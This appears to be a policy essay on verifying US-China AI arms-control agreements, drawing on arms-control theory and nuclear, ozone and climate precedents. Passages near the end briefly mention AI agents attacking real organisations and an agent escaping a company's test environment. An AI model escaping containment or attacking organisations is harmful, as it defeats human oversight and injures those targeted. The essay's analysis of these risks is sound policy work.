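In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The second state rewards the first for restraint and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The first state keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs k and has a probability λ of producing the weapon in a given period. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than if the other state caught and punished it. The left side is what the cheating state could lose. S is the largest reward the other state can offer, and τ is the probability that monitoring exposes a programme that has not yet succeeded. δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs.

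More access raises τ, and the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is the amount of monitoring the agreement needs. A weapon that a state can build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance of power, needs more. Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough, and then the inspected state doesn't have to open anything. Otherwise it must grant access, which also improves its rival's prospects in a conflict. Beyond some point, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state won't grant access beyond that point, so a deal that relies on access is possible only if

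access needed for assurance ≤ access the inspected state will tolerate.

If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the second quantity would have no limit, and a deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

An invented scale of inspectors' access shows how technology can help or hurt. A 0 means no access beyond what satellites can see, and 100 means inspectors may go anywhere at any time.

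| Situation | Access needed | Access tolerated | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 30 | No, the gap is 10 |
| After a better sensor | 25 | 30 | Yes, anywhere from 25 to 30 |
| After better analysis of the same data | 25 | 20 | No, the gap is 5 |

The sensor might be a power meter that detects a large training run from outside the building, so inspectors no longer need to go in. The better analysis might be software that works out from the same readings how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The inspected state then reveals more without handing over more data, so it tolerates less access. Better analysis could also reduce the access needed, but if the access needed fell only to 22, there would still be no deal.

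States are more likely to accept a monitoring tool that offers what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) calls "demonstrable control", meaning that the tool collects only what the parties agreed and the inspected state can confirm this. A fixed camera can meet both requirements, but a human inspector cannot, because the host can confiscate her notes but cannot control what she remembers. An advanced sensor may also fail to meet them, because explaining how it works could reveal the monitoring state's technology. Vaynman expects AI in monitoring to make agreements less likely, largely because neither side could be sure what the other's algorithms would extract from the data.

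### Iraq, interwar Britain and the INF Treaty

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct international inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

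A government may also want to hide how weak it is. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers worried that France, a friendly country, would see that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see under construction.

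Negotiators can reduce the conflict, as they did for the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a prohibited type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

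These cases fit the theory well, but the condition shows only when a deal is possible. Both sides must first be open to one, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* concludes that North Korea was apparently unwilling to give up its nuclear weapons on any terms. Timing may also matter. Vaynman's recent book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

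### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

The condition is harder to meet for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which affects how much access inspectors need. The second is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which affects how much else inspectors would learn.

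| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on each state's intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

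Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Between 1978 and 1989, the superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. The Reagan administration also considered inspections an unacceptable risk because of the information they would reveal.

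The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing verification system. Chayes recalls in *Arms Control and Verification* that, as a result, outsiders could not establish the cause of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk until relations improved. The anthrax turned out to have come from a military facility, although the Soviet Union had joined the convention.

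A technology can also become easier to inspect. Satellites made it possible to count missiles for the SALT agreements, but Vaynman and Volpe also credit the growing difference between military missiles and space rockets. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known centres. Governments could similarly ask companies to keep large training runs and military work in separate data centres, but the companies would lose flexibility.

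Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect military AI systems to be nearly indistinguishable from civilian ones without access to their inner workings, and they doubt that states would grant that access. Their forecast concerns limits on military AI, which few narrow agreements would attempt. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, even though governments could then respond to violations only after the damage was done.

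The computing hardware behind frontier models is easier to inspect than the models themselves. Daley places it between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large installation with conspicuous power and cooling needs, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

### How much checking is enough

The access needed for assurance also depends on how much risk a government will accept. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) follows the American debate on nuclear test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's account of her work, instruments limit what a government can know, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. The dispute over three or seven inspections was a disagreement about tolerable risk. The superpowers also started from different principles. In a 1985 study for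 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass explains that the United States considered promises to disarm empty without adequate control, while the Soviet Union regarded verification without disarmament as little better than espionage.

Politicians can also use doubts about verification to block an agreement they dislike for other reasons. According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a nuclear test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. A country could possibly muffle an explosion in an underground cavity, but opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to cheating and reject the ban over any remaining chance of an undetected test.

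Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because inspections are risky. If inspections were harmless, the other side could allow as many as the most suspicious senator wanted. This argument holds for a senator who would accept an agreement if the evidence were good enough, but not for one who wants to continue testing and would raise the standard whenever negotiators met it. Gallagher's explanation is therefore still needed alongside theirs.

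### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems make each other worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, and a joint secretariat compares the declarations with records of chip use. He assumes that both governments want early warning of the other's progress and that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring while it was ahead.

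On the invented scale, suppose the agreement begins with 25 units needed and 30 tolerated. The inspected state then realises what AI could infer from its records. Even a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip outages might show how reliable the country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, or keep them until it had better software. The inspected state therefore restricts access to 20 units. This makes the other government less certain about compliance, and opponents at home use the uncertainty to demand 35. The inspected state then fears espionage more and tolerates only 15, so an agreement that began with five units to spare is now 20 short.

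Once better algorithms made the compute threshold obsolete, critics could also fairly say that the agreement no longer covered the models it was meant to cover.

Daley proposes "filterability" to slow the loop. Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did something similar for missiles. For AI, a device might report only whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

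Even that answer could help reveal a run's approximate size if inspectors could repeat the question with a different threshold each time. Seven yes-or-no answers would place the run in one of 128 size ranges. Daley therefore wants engineers to test what leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. Recent research has reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he concedes that no one knows whether filtering would work against a determined state.

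No government has negotiated this kind of agreement on AI, so the loop is still a prediction. The INF talks moved in the opposite direction once both sides reassessed the risk. But a missile factory does not produce years of digital records that a rival can store and reanalyse later.

### What each component exposes

Of the four components of a narrow agreement, incident alerts generally expose the least and joint monitoring the most.

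| Component, least revealing first | What a rival might learn | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That a developer lost control of a model, how quickly it noticed, perhaps a software flaw | Facts about one event |
| Shared tests | Which dangers a government tests for and how; for closed models, what the strongest ones can do | None for open-weight models; supervised use of closed ones |
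| Scientist exchanges | Whatever visitors notice and remember | Little, unless they have to confirm a claim |
| Joint monitoring | Computing capacity, military customers, training methods, unreleased models | Extensive, especially to show that no secret training is under way |

The sender of an incident alert decides what to include. Over several years, the alerts would show how often a country's developers lose control of their models, which might tempt its government to report fewer incidents. A rival would have to monitor every laboratory to prove that every incident had been reported, so an alert system has to work without that proof.

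Shared tests of open-weight models reveal the testers' methods but nothing about private systems. Testing a closed model without its safeguards is far more sensitive and may reveal more than a simple count of chips would. Scientist exchanges are more sensitive than most shared tests because the host has less control over what information gets out. The host can choose the topic and the room, but a capable visitor will also learn from the questions her colleagues avoid.

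Monitoring meets the condition least easily. The US National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos, so detailed logs from the computers that run the model might reveal intelligence work. Monitoring could also expose commercial secrets like those Anthropic removed from METR's report. Checking where chips are located reveals the least of any monitoring method. Washington and Beijing could begin alerts and tests of open-weight models without resolving the conflict between checking and secrecy, but they would have to resolve it before they could agree to monitor training runs.

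### Voluntary exchanges

Supporters of voluntary exchanges can object that the condition doesn't apply to such exchanges. MacCarthy and Schonander's parallel approach, for example, involves no verification, so it requires no access, and any level of tolerance for access is enough.

Unverified information may be false or selective. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will publish anything it can credibly reveal to its own advantage, whether or not there is an agreement. If so, voluntary reports will contain mostly what a government wants its rival to know. DeepSeek's flattering benchmark results and Anthropic's understated risk report are already reasons for caution about what AI companies disclose. Voluntary reports can also reveal more than a government intends, because a rival may draw conclusions from the omissions.

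How much this matters depends on the type of information. If China shares a method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, American scientists can try it and see whether it works. But they have little way to check a Chinese report that none of the country's unreleased models has dangerous abilities. Voluntary exchanges are therefore much better suited to sharing methods and warnings than to reassuring a rival.

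In a Korea Times column, Catherine Thorbecke considers trust unrealistic but thinks each side could learn enough about the other's fears and safety work to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Selective information could help provide this modest reassurance if officials can question the people who supply it, but it would not be enough for a government about to accept limits.

### The charge that China would sign and cheat

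In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China, which is behind in models and chips, would then catch up.

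As evidence, they argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. On AI, they describe how prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. According to a note at the end, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, which includes the chip evidence, and the authors edited it.

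The chip cases show that buyers evade American rules that China never accepted, not that China breaks its own promises. China's 2015 promise on cyber theft is a closer test, and the evidence on whether China kept it is mixed. The Soviet record is stronger as a warning about agreements without inspections, as Sverdlovsk shows. Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing cannot be inspected, yet they want Washington to enforce stricter controls on chips, including those already in use. If officials can track chips well enough to enforce those controls, inspectors could probably count at least some of them under an agreement.

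In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is still possible when a state intends to cheat, but it requires more access. The model assumes that the other state punishes the violations it discovers. The National Institute for Public Policy's occasional paper of August 2026 contends that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Dodge and Hochberg note that governments also knew about German violations of the Versailles treaty and did not stop them. Better monitoring will not deter a state that expects no punishment. This is a serious objection to binding limits, but it matters less for incident alerts and shared tests, because a government that cheats on them gains little and its rival has given up nothing.

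### The fear of containment

Beijing suspects that Washington wants to use safety talks to hold China back. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi called for human control of AI but objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

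American policy partly supports this suspicion. Washington has repeatedly cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and it tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit. Dodge and Hochberg recommend denying AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible. The infiltration of the Iraq inspections also gives any US rival reason to be wary of inspectors.

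But the evidence does not show that safety is a pretext. Washington and Beijing left export controls out of their September talks on AI incidents. Chinese researchers also study these dangers on their own initiative, and Concordia AI found that their monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Beijing could also use the fear of containment as an excuse to refuse access that would reveal smuggled chips or poor safety practices. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from real fear or from having something to hide, and American officials misread the same kind of refusal in Iraq.

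American and Chinese fears are hard to allay at the same time. If the United States promised not to use a count of China's chips to enforce export controls, it would have to overlook any violations the count revealed, and the National Institute for Public Policy already accuses it of overlooking too much.

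## Whether a narrow agreement leads to a wider one

Many supporters of narrow agreements expect that easy measures, such as incident alerts, will make it possible to agree on harder ones, such as limits on training. The historical evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

### The case for starting small

Limited cooperation leaves behind working offices, methods both sides have tried, and staff who know their counterparts. The seismologists who tested monitoring networks from 1976 to 1996 built up all three. A single meeting builds very little. The US-China talks in Geneva, for example, lapsed after one round.

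These institutions and methods make the next agreement easier to write and check. Experts had already tried out a seismic network similar to the one in the 1996 nuclear test ban, so its negotiators did not have to invent one. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) recommends steps that governments can take now to improve the chances of later agreements on military AI. But such preparation does not reduce what a government loses by giving up a weapon or a training run.

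Finally, governments have to use what they have built. Belfield expects the first rules to create pressure for more, because governments will want to close loopholes and stop others from free-riding. An American company that has to pay for safety tests, for example, has a reason to want its Chinese competitors to face the same tests. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that a duty to report AI incidents could increase public support for stronger measures, because people may respond only to harm they can see. A confidential channel between two governments would not have this effect unless they published some of the reports.

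The last step in the argument, from a narrow agreement to a wider one, is the weakest. The seismologists' work was ready when governments finally decided to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests, but it did not cause that decision.

### How a first step can get in the way

A limited measure can reduce the political demand for a larger one. The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and this probably weakened the pressure for a complete ban, which governments did not conclude for another 33 years. An AI hotline could similarly let a president tell voters that he had dealt with the danger. Joint tests could also mislead people who took a good result as proof that a model was safe.

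Negotiators also tend to leave out whatever is hardest to agree on, which may be the most dangerous activity. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers while the number of warheads grew. An AI agreement that covered only public models would miss the unreleased ones that companies use to speed up their own research.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that limits become harder to verify the longer governments wait, because AI chips spread to more places, more companies learn to make them, and AI may begin to automate AI research. A wider agreement could therefore become harder to achieve even while a narrow one builds institutions to support it.

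A narrow agreement can displace a wider one only if the wider one was available. No government is now negotiating limits on AI training, so a hotline probably does little to displace them. That would change if a serious accident made limits politically possible and governments offered a better hotline instead.

### What a record of compliance shows

If the United States and China complied with a narrow agreement for several years, supporters would probably cite this as evidence that the two were ready for a wider one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why compliance might not show this. They were responding to scholars who had found that states generally comply with international rules, even with little enforcement. These scholars concluded that governments should treat violations as problems to manage, with little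 need for punishment, and that this approach was the key to future cooperation.

Downs and colleagues largely accept the facts but reject the conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to write, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper measures the "depth" of an agreement by how far states depart from what they would have done without it.

Suppose a government promises to test ten new models a year, when it would have tested nine anyway, and it tests all ten. Compliance is perfect, but the agreement has produced only one extra test. Under a different agreement, the government must cancel four large training runs and cancels three. Compliance is 75 per cent, yet this agreement has changed its conduct much more. It also gives the government a stronger motive to cheat. Downs and colleagues argue that agreements that require bigger changes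 therefore need stronger enforcement, so a good record under an undemanding agreement is weak evidence of how a state would behave under a demanding one.

When a large agreement follows a small one, the small one may not be the cause, because governments that already want better relations are more likely to sign both. In an invented example, some of 20 pairs of rivals sign a small agreement. Half of the pairs with improving relations later sign a large agreement, whether or not they signed a small one.

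| | Relations improving | Relations not improving | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a small agreement | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Of these, later signed a large one | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Signed no small agreement | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Of these, later signed a large one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pairs of countries that signed a small agreement are four times as likely to sign a large one, although the small agreement has no effect on whether they do. The nuclear agreements of 1971 and 1972 could fit this pattern, since the same improvement in relations may have produced both the promise to report accidents and the limits on missiles.

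In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that a group can cooperate more deeply if it starts with a few members and admits others in sequence. They test this on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The six founders of the European Economic Community could agree on closer integration than a larger group with reluctant members would have accepted, and later members had to join on those terms.

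For AI, this strategy would start with the countries most willing to accept strict rules, perhaps some of those that already test models together. But most of them do not build the leading models. The United States and China do, and neither has shown much willingness to accept limits. A strict agreement among the willing countries could therefore restrain almost none of the leading developers.

### Ozone, climate and biological weapons

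Three other international efforts show how differently a first agreement can develop.

| | First agreement | Attempt to go further | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985: research and cooperation, no binding cuts | Montreal Protocol, 1987: cuts in the main ozone-depleting chemicals | In 1990 the parties agreed to phase the main chemicals out completely |
| Climate | UN framework convention, 1992: a general aim of stabilising greenhouse gases | Kyoto Protocol, 1997: binding limits for developed countries | The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target |
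| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: a complete ban without inspection | Talks on a verification protocol, until 2001 | The talks failed, and there is still no standing inspection |

The ozone agreements are the best example for people who want to start small. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that the governments that signed the Vienna Convention were too uncertain about the problem to commit to specific measures, so they committed to research. Two months after they signed, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Only a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The later Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and allowed a two-thirds majority of its members to tighten existing cuts for all members.

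Governments negotiated under the Vienna Convention, but their reasons to agree came from the ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The voting rule then made later steps easier. Under the 1963 nuclear test ban, by contrast, each original party could veto any extension.

Finke doubts that AI governance could follow the same order. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, which gave governments time for research before they set limits. AI is improving much faster, so he would impose limits first and use the time to work out when to relax them. This would address the delay, but governments would have to accept limits, the hardest part, at the start.

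The climate agreements show that institutions can grow for decades without securing deep limits on emissions. The framework convention has a secretariat, annual conferences and regular reports. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and it has left the Paris Agreement twice. According to Finke, only 57 of the 194 Paris parties had submitted their latest national plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Fossil fuels were part of almost every industry and had no cheap replacement for many uses. AI may come to resemble fossil fuels more than it resembles the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

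Some scholars still recommend a framework convention for AI, which would set broad duties first and add detail in later protocols. Villalobos and Maas, as cited in Scholefield and colleagues' review, suggest listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one. A timetable would make delays easier to see, but governments could still refuse to sign.

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a broad ban and left verification for later. It has 189 parties and none has withdrawn, yet Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated it. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The members have since relied on voluntary confidence-building measures, which have not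 led to inspections either. Once states had a treaty that banned the weapons on paper, they had less reason to accept the burdens of verifying compliance.

Research by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, finds that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. The contrast between the cases above is consistent with that finding, since the Montreal Protocol used trade to reward members and put pressure on outsiders, while the climate and biological weapons agreements have had no comparable incentive.

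### Plans that join small steps to large ones

Several proposals for AI try to plan in advance every stage from a narrow agreement to a wider one. They differ most in what would move governments from one stage to the next.

| Plan | Early measures | Main limit | What triggers the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Joint declaration, secure channels, notice of large training runs | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No stated condition |
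| Scholefield and colleagues | Security audits, checks on cloud customers, incident reports | Pause in developing a dangerous model | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| Belfield | National rules and shared tests | Certified national rules as a condition for importing advanced chips | Rising risk, with chips as the reward |
| Finke | None; limits come first | Cap on training compute | Agreed conditions for raising the cap |

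#### A staged halt

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that decides by consensus.

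The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. A company with about 290 H100 chips could reach it in 100 days, and training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took roughly four times that amount. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not repeat the training runs that produced the strongest ones.

The draft would also require owners to move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At the useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in

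10²² / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or 18 days.

A small private cluster would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so it could quickly evade the monitoring rule but could not practically carry out a banned run by itself.

Scher and colleagues want a global halt because they think narrower restraint would only gain time. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US-China pause without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They accept that under their treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead and secrets might be exposed.

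An appendix describes five stages that could lead there. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips. In the second stage they would set up secure channels, disclose their most important AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. In the third they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage, and the fifth would focus on making superintelligence safe.

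Scher and colleagues present their staged scenario as hypothetical, not as a recommendation, and set no condition for leaving any of the early stages. MIRI expects political will to come from a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. The summer of 2026 partly tested this expectation. After AI agents attacked real organisations, governments agreed to set up an incident channel and companies let in embedded evaluators. No government accepted a limit on training, so a near miss may lead only to measures that are already easy.

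#### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that specifies what would trigger a pause in development. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. Governments could sign without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because a sceptic would expect the institutes never to call for a pause.

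Deciding what result should count is difficult. Righetti, whose work the review discusses, recommends starting from evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give evidence that a model was safe. With current methods, development of a dangerous model could continue under the first approach for lack of proof, while the second could stop development of a harmless one.

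The institutes might also disagree. If either the American or the Chinese institute could order a pause, each government could stop the other's companies. If both had to agree, each government could block a pause to protect its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues give authority to an international network of institutes, but the existing network does not include China.

Other draft treaties differ even on where regulation should begin. The thresholds in the review range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, ten thousand times as high, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Some drafts would let a joint international laboratory train models above the limit for everyone else, but Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt it.

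#### Access to chips as a reward

Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to check it, an agreement on advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. Under the chip agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This offers governments a concrete benefit at each step, much as the Montreal Protocol did with trade.

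The incentive would work best on countries that need foreign chips and can buy them freely if they comply. China already faces American export controls and is developing its own chips. Agreements with adversaries come last in Belfield's plan for the joint project, so China could easily see the early stages as a coalition against it. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades, and acknowledges that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large data centres.

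#### How the limits would end

A government might be more willing to accept limits if it knew how they could end. Finke found that none of the international agreements he surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. Most only include terms for a dissatisfied member to leave.

He proposes a five-year compute cap. During that time, a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could therefore reject every condition and then refuse the extension.

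Finke also considers making the absence of serious AI incidents a condition for lifting the cap. He warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. A government that wanted to lift it would have a motive to hide incidents, which could undermine an alert system the two sides had already built.

Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Members could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would also have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The longer period protects the agreement better, but a government that doubts it will want to stay may refuse to join on those terms.

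### Five differences from nuclear weapons

The nuclear agreements of 1959 to 1972 are the usual precedent for starting with a narrow agreement. AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that affect how far this precedent applies.

In nuclear arms control, governments negotiated over warheads and test sites they controlled, but private companies own the leading AI models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. Their institute held a conference at Pacific Grove, California, in April 2026, where more than 100 experts from government, industry and universities discussed nuclear and biological risks from AI. The organisers later published seven principles, including human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and plan a second meeting for April 2027.

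Perry World House (2026) also sees an advantage in private ownership. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. This helps with shared tests, but less with limits, which companies could challenge in court or lobby to weaken.

Civilian use also makes restraint more expensive. Stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere cost ordinary businesses almost nothing, whereas a cap on AI training would affect products throughout the economy. Nuclear power is a closer comparison than nuclear testing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and Belfield's offer of chips follows the same idea.

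Violations are harder to see in AI than they were under the 1963 test ban. A large training run is fairly easy to notice, but Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation during use, without a new training run. Research on algorithms is even harder to observe. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds may be critical, so intelligence agencies could follow many of them. They concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

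A government that detected a forbidden nuclear test could respond before its rival built many weapons of the new design, but if monitors discover a banned AI model only after it has been trained, the developer may already have copied it.

The speed of AI progress makes slow diplomacy riskier. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal by Heim and Koessler to revise AI compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft has a review every three years, but it lets the head of its technical body change important thresholds immediately. Such a change can stand for up to 30 days before the council must approve it.

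Perry World House thinks people often exaggerate this problem. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement reached now could still shape how they use it. That is a good argument for rules on AI in nuclear command systems, but it does not apply to an agent that escapes from a company's test environment, because the agent can do harm without an army adopting it.

The greatest difference may be that a lead in AI could be decisive. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A government that expects its AI lead to become a lasting monopoly has no similar reason for restraint. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and the superpowers agreed to limit their main forces only after the Soviet Union had caught up.

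Scher and colleagues think no one could control a superintelligence, so they would deny that winning the race brings a monopoly worth having. A government that believed them would have reason to stop even while it was ahead. The prospects for limits therefore depend heavily on what leaders believe about a technology that does not yet exist. Incident alerts do not require leaders to settle whether a superintelligence could be controlled, because either way they have reason to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

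Daley calls his comparison with nuclear arms control "methodological, not strategic". The comparison can help engineers design inspections, but it gives little reason to expect governments to want limits.

### The decline of verified agreements

Much of the nuclear arms control built after 1972 has also been lost. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted the agreements by oversight. In the group with the strongest oversight, an independent body can check compliance. In others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight.

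Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Two followed in the 2010s, including New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement.

The study came out of a two-day research event, and its count of new agreements leaves out verification that continues under old ones, such as international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the change since the 1990s is too large to dismiss.

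The end of New START is strong evidence against the idea that institutions lead governments from one agreement to the next. Washington and Moscow had a permanent system for exchanging notices, trained inspectors and more than 50 years of experience with nuclear limits, but these did not save the treaty. Perry World House blames the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal, and better procedures could not have removed either.

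Other forums are doing no better. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft. The US-China channel is therefore unlikely to get much help from nuclear diplomacy.

Wan and colleagues still see an opportunity for a treaty on AI weapons if states act before their armed forces depend on such weapons. They recommend the method that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose supporters agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The convention attracted 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A similar treaty could make some uses of AI less respectable, but it could not limit frontier training, because nearly all of that training takes place in the countries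 most likely to stay out.

### No treaty, or more than a narrow one

Some critics reject any treaty that limits AI. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. The newsletter longwalls, whose author has also written with Dodge, argues that no country can be a great power without its own cutting-edge AI. On this view, even a well-verified limit would require a government to give up something it needs for its economy and defence.

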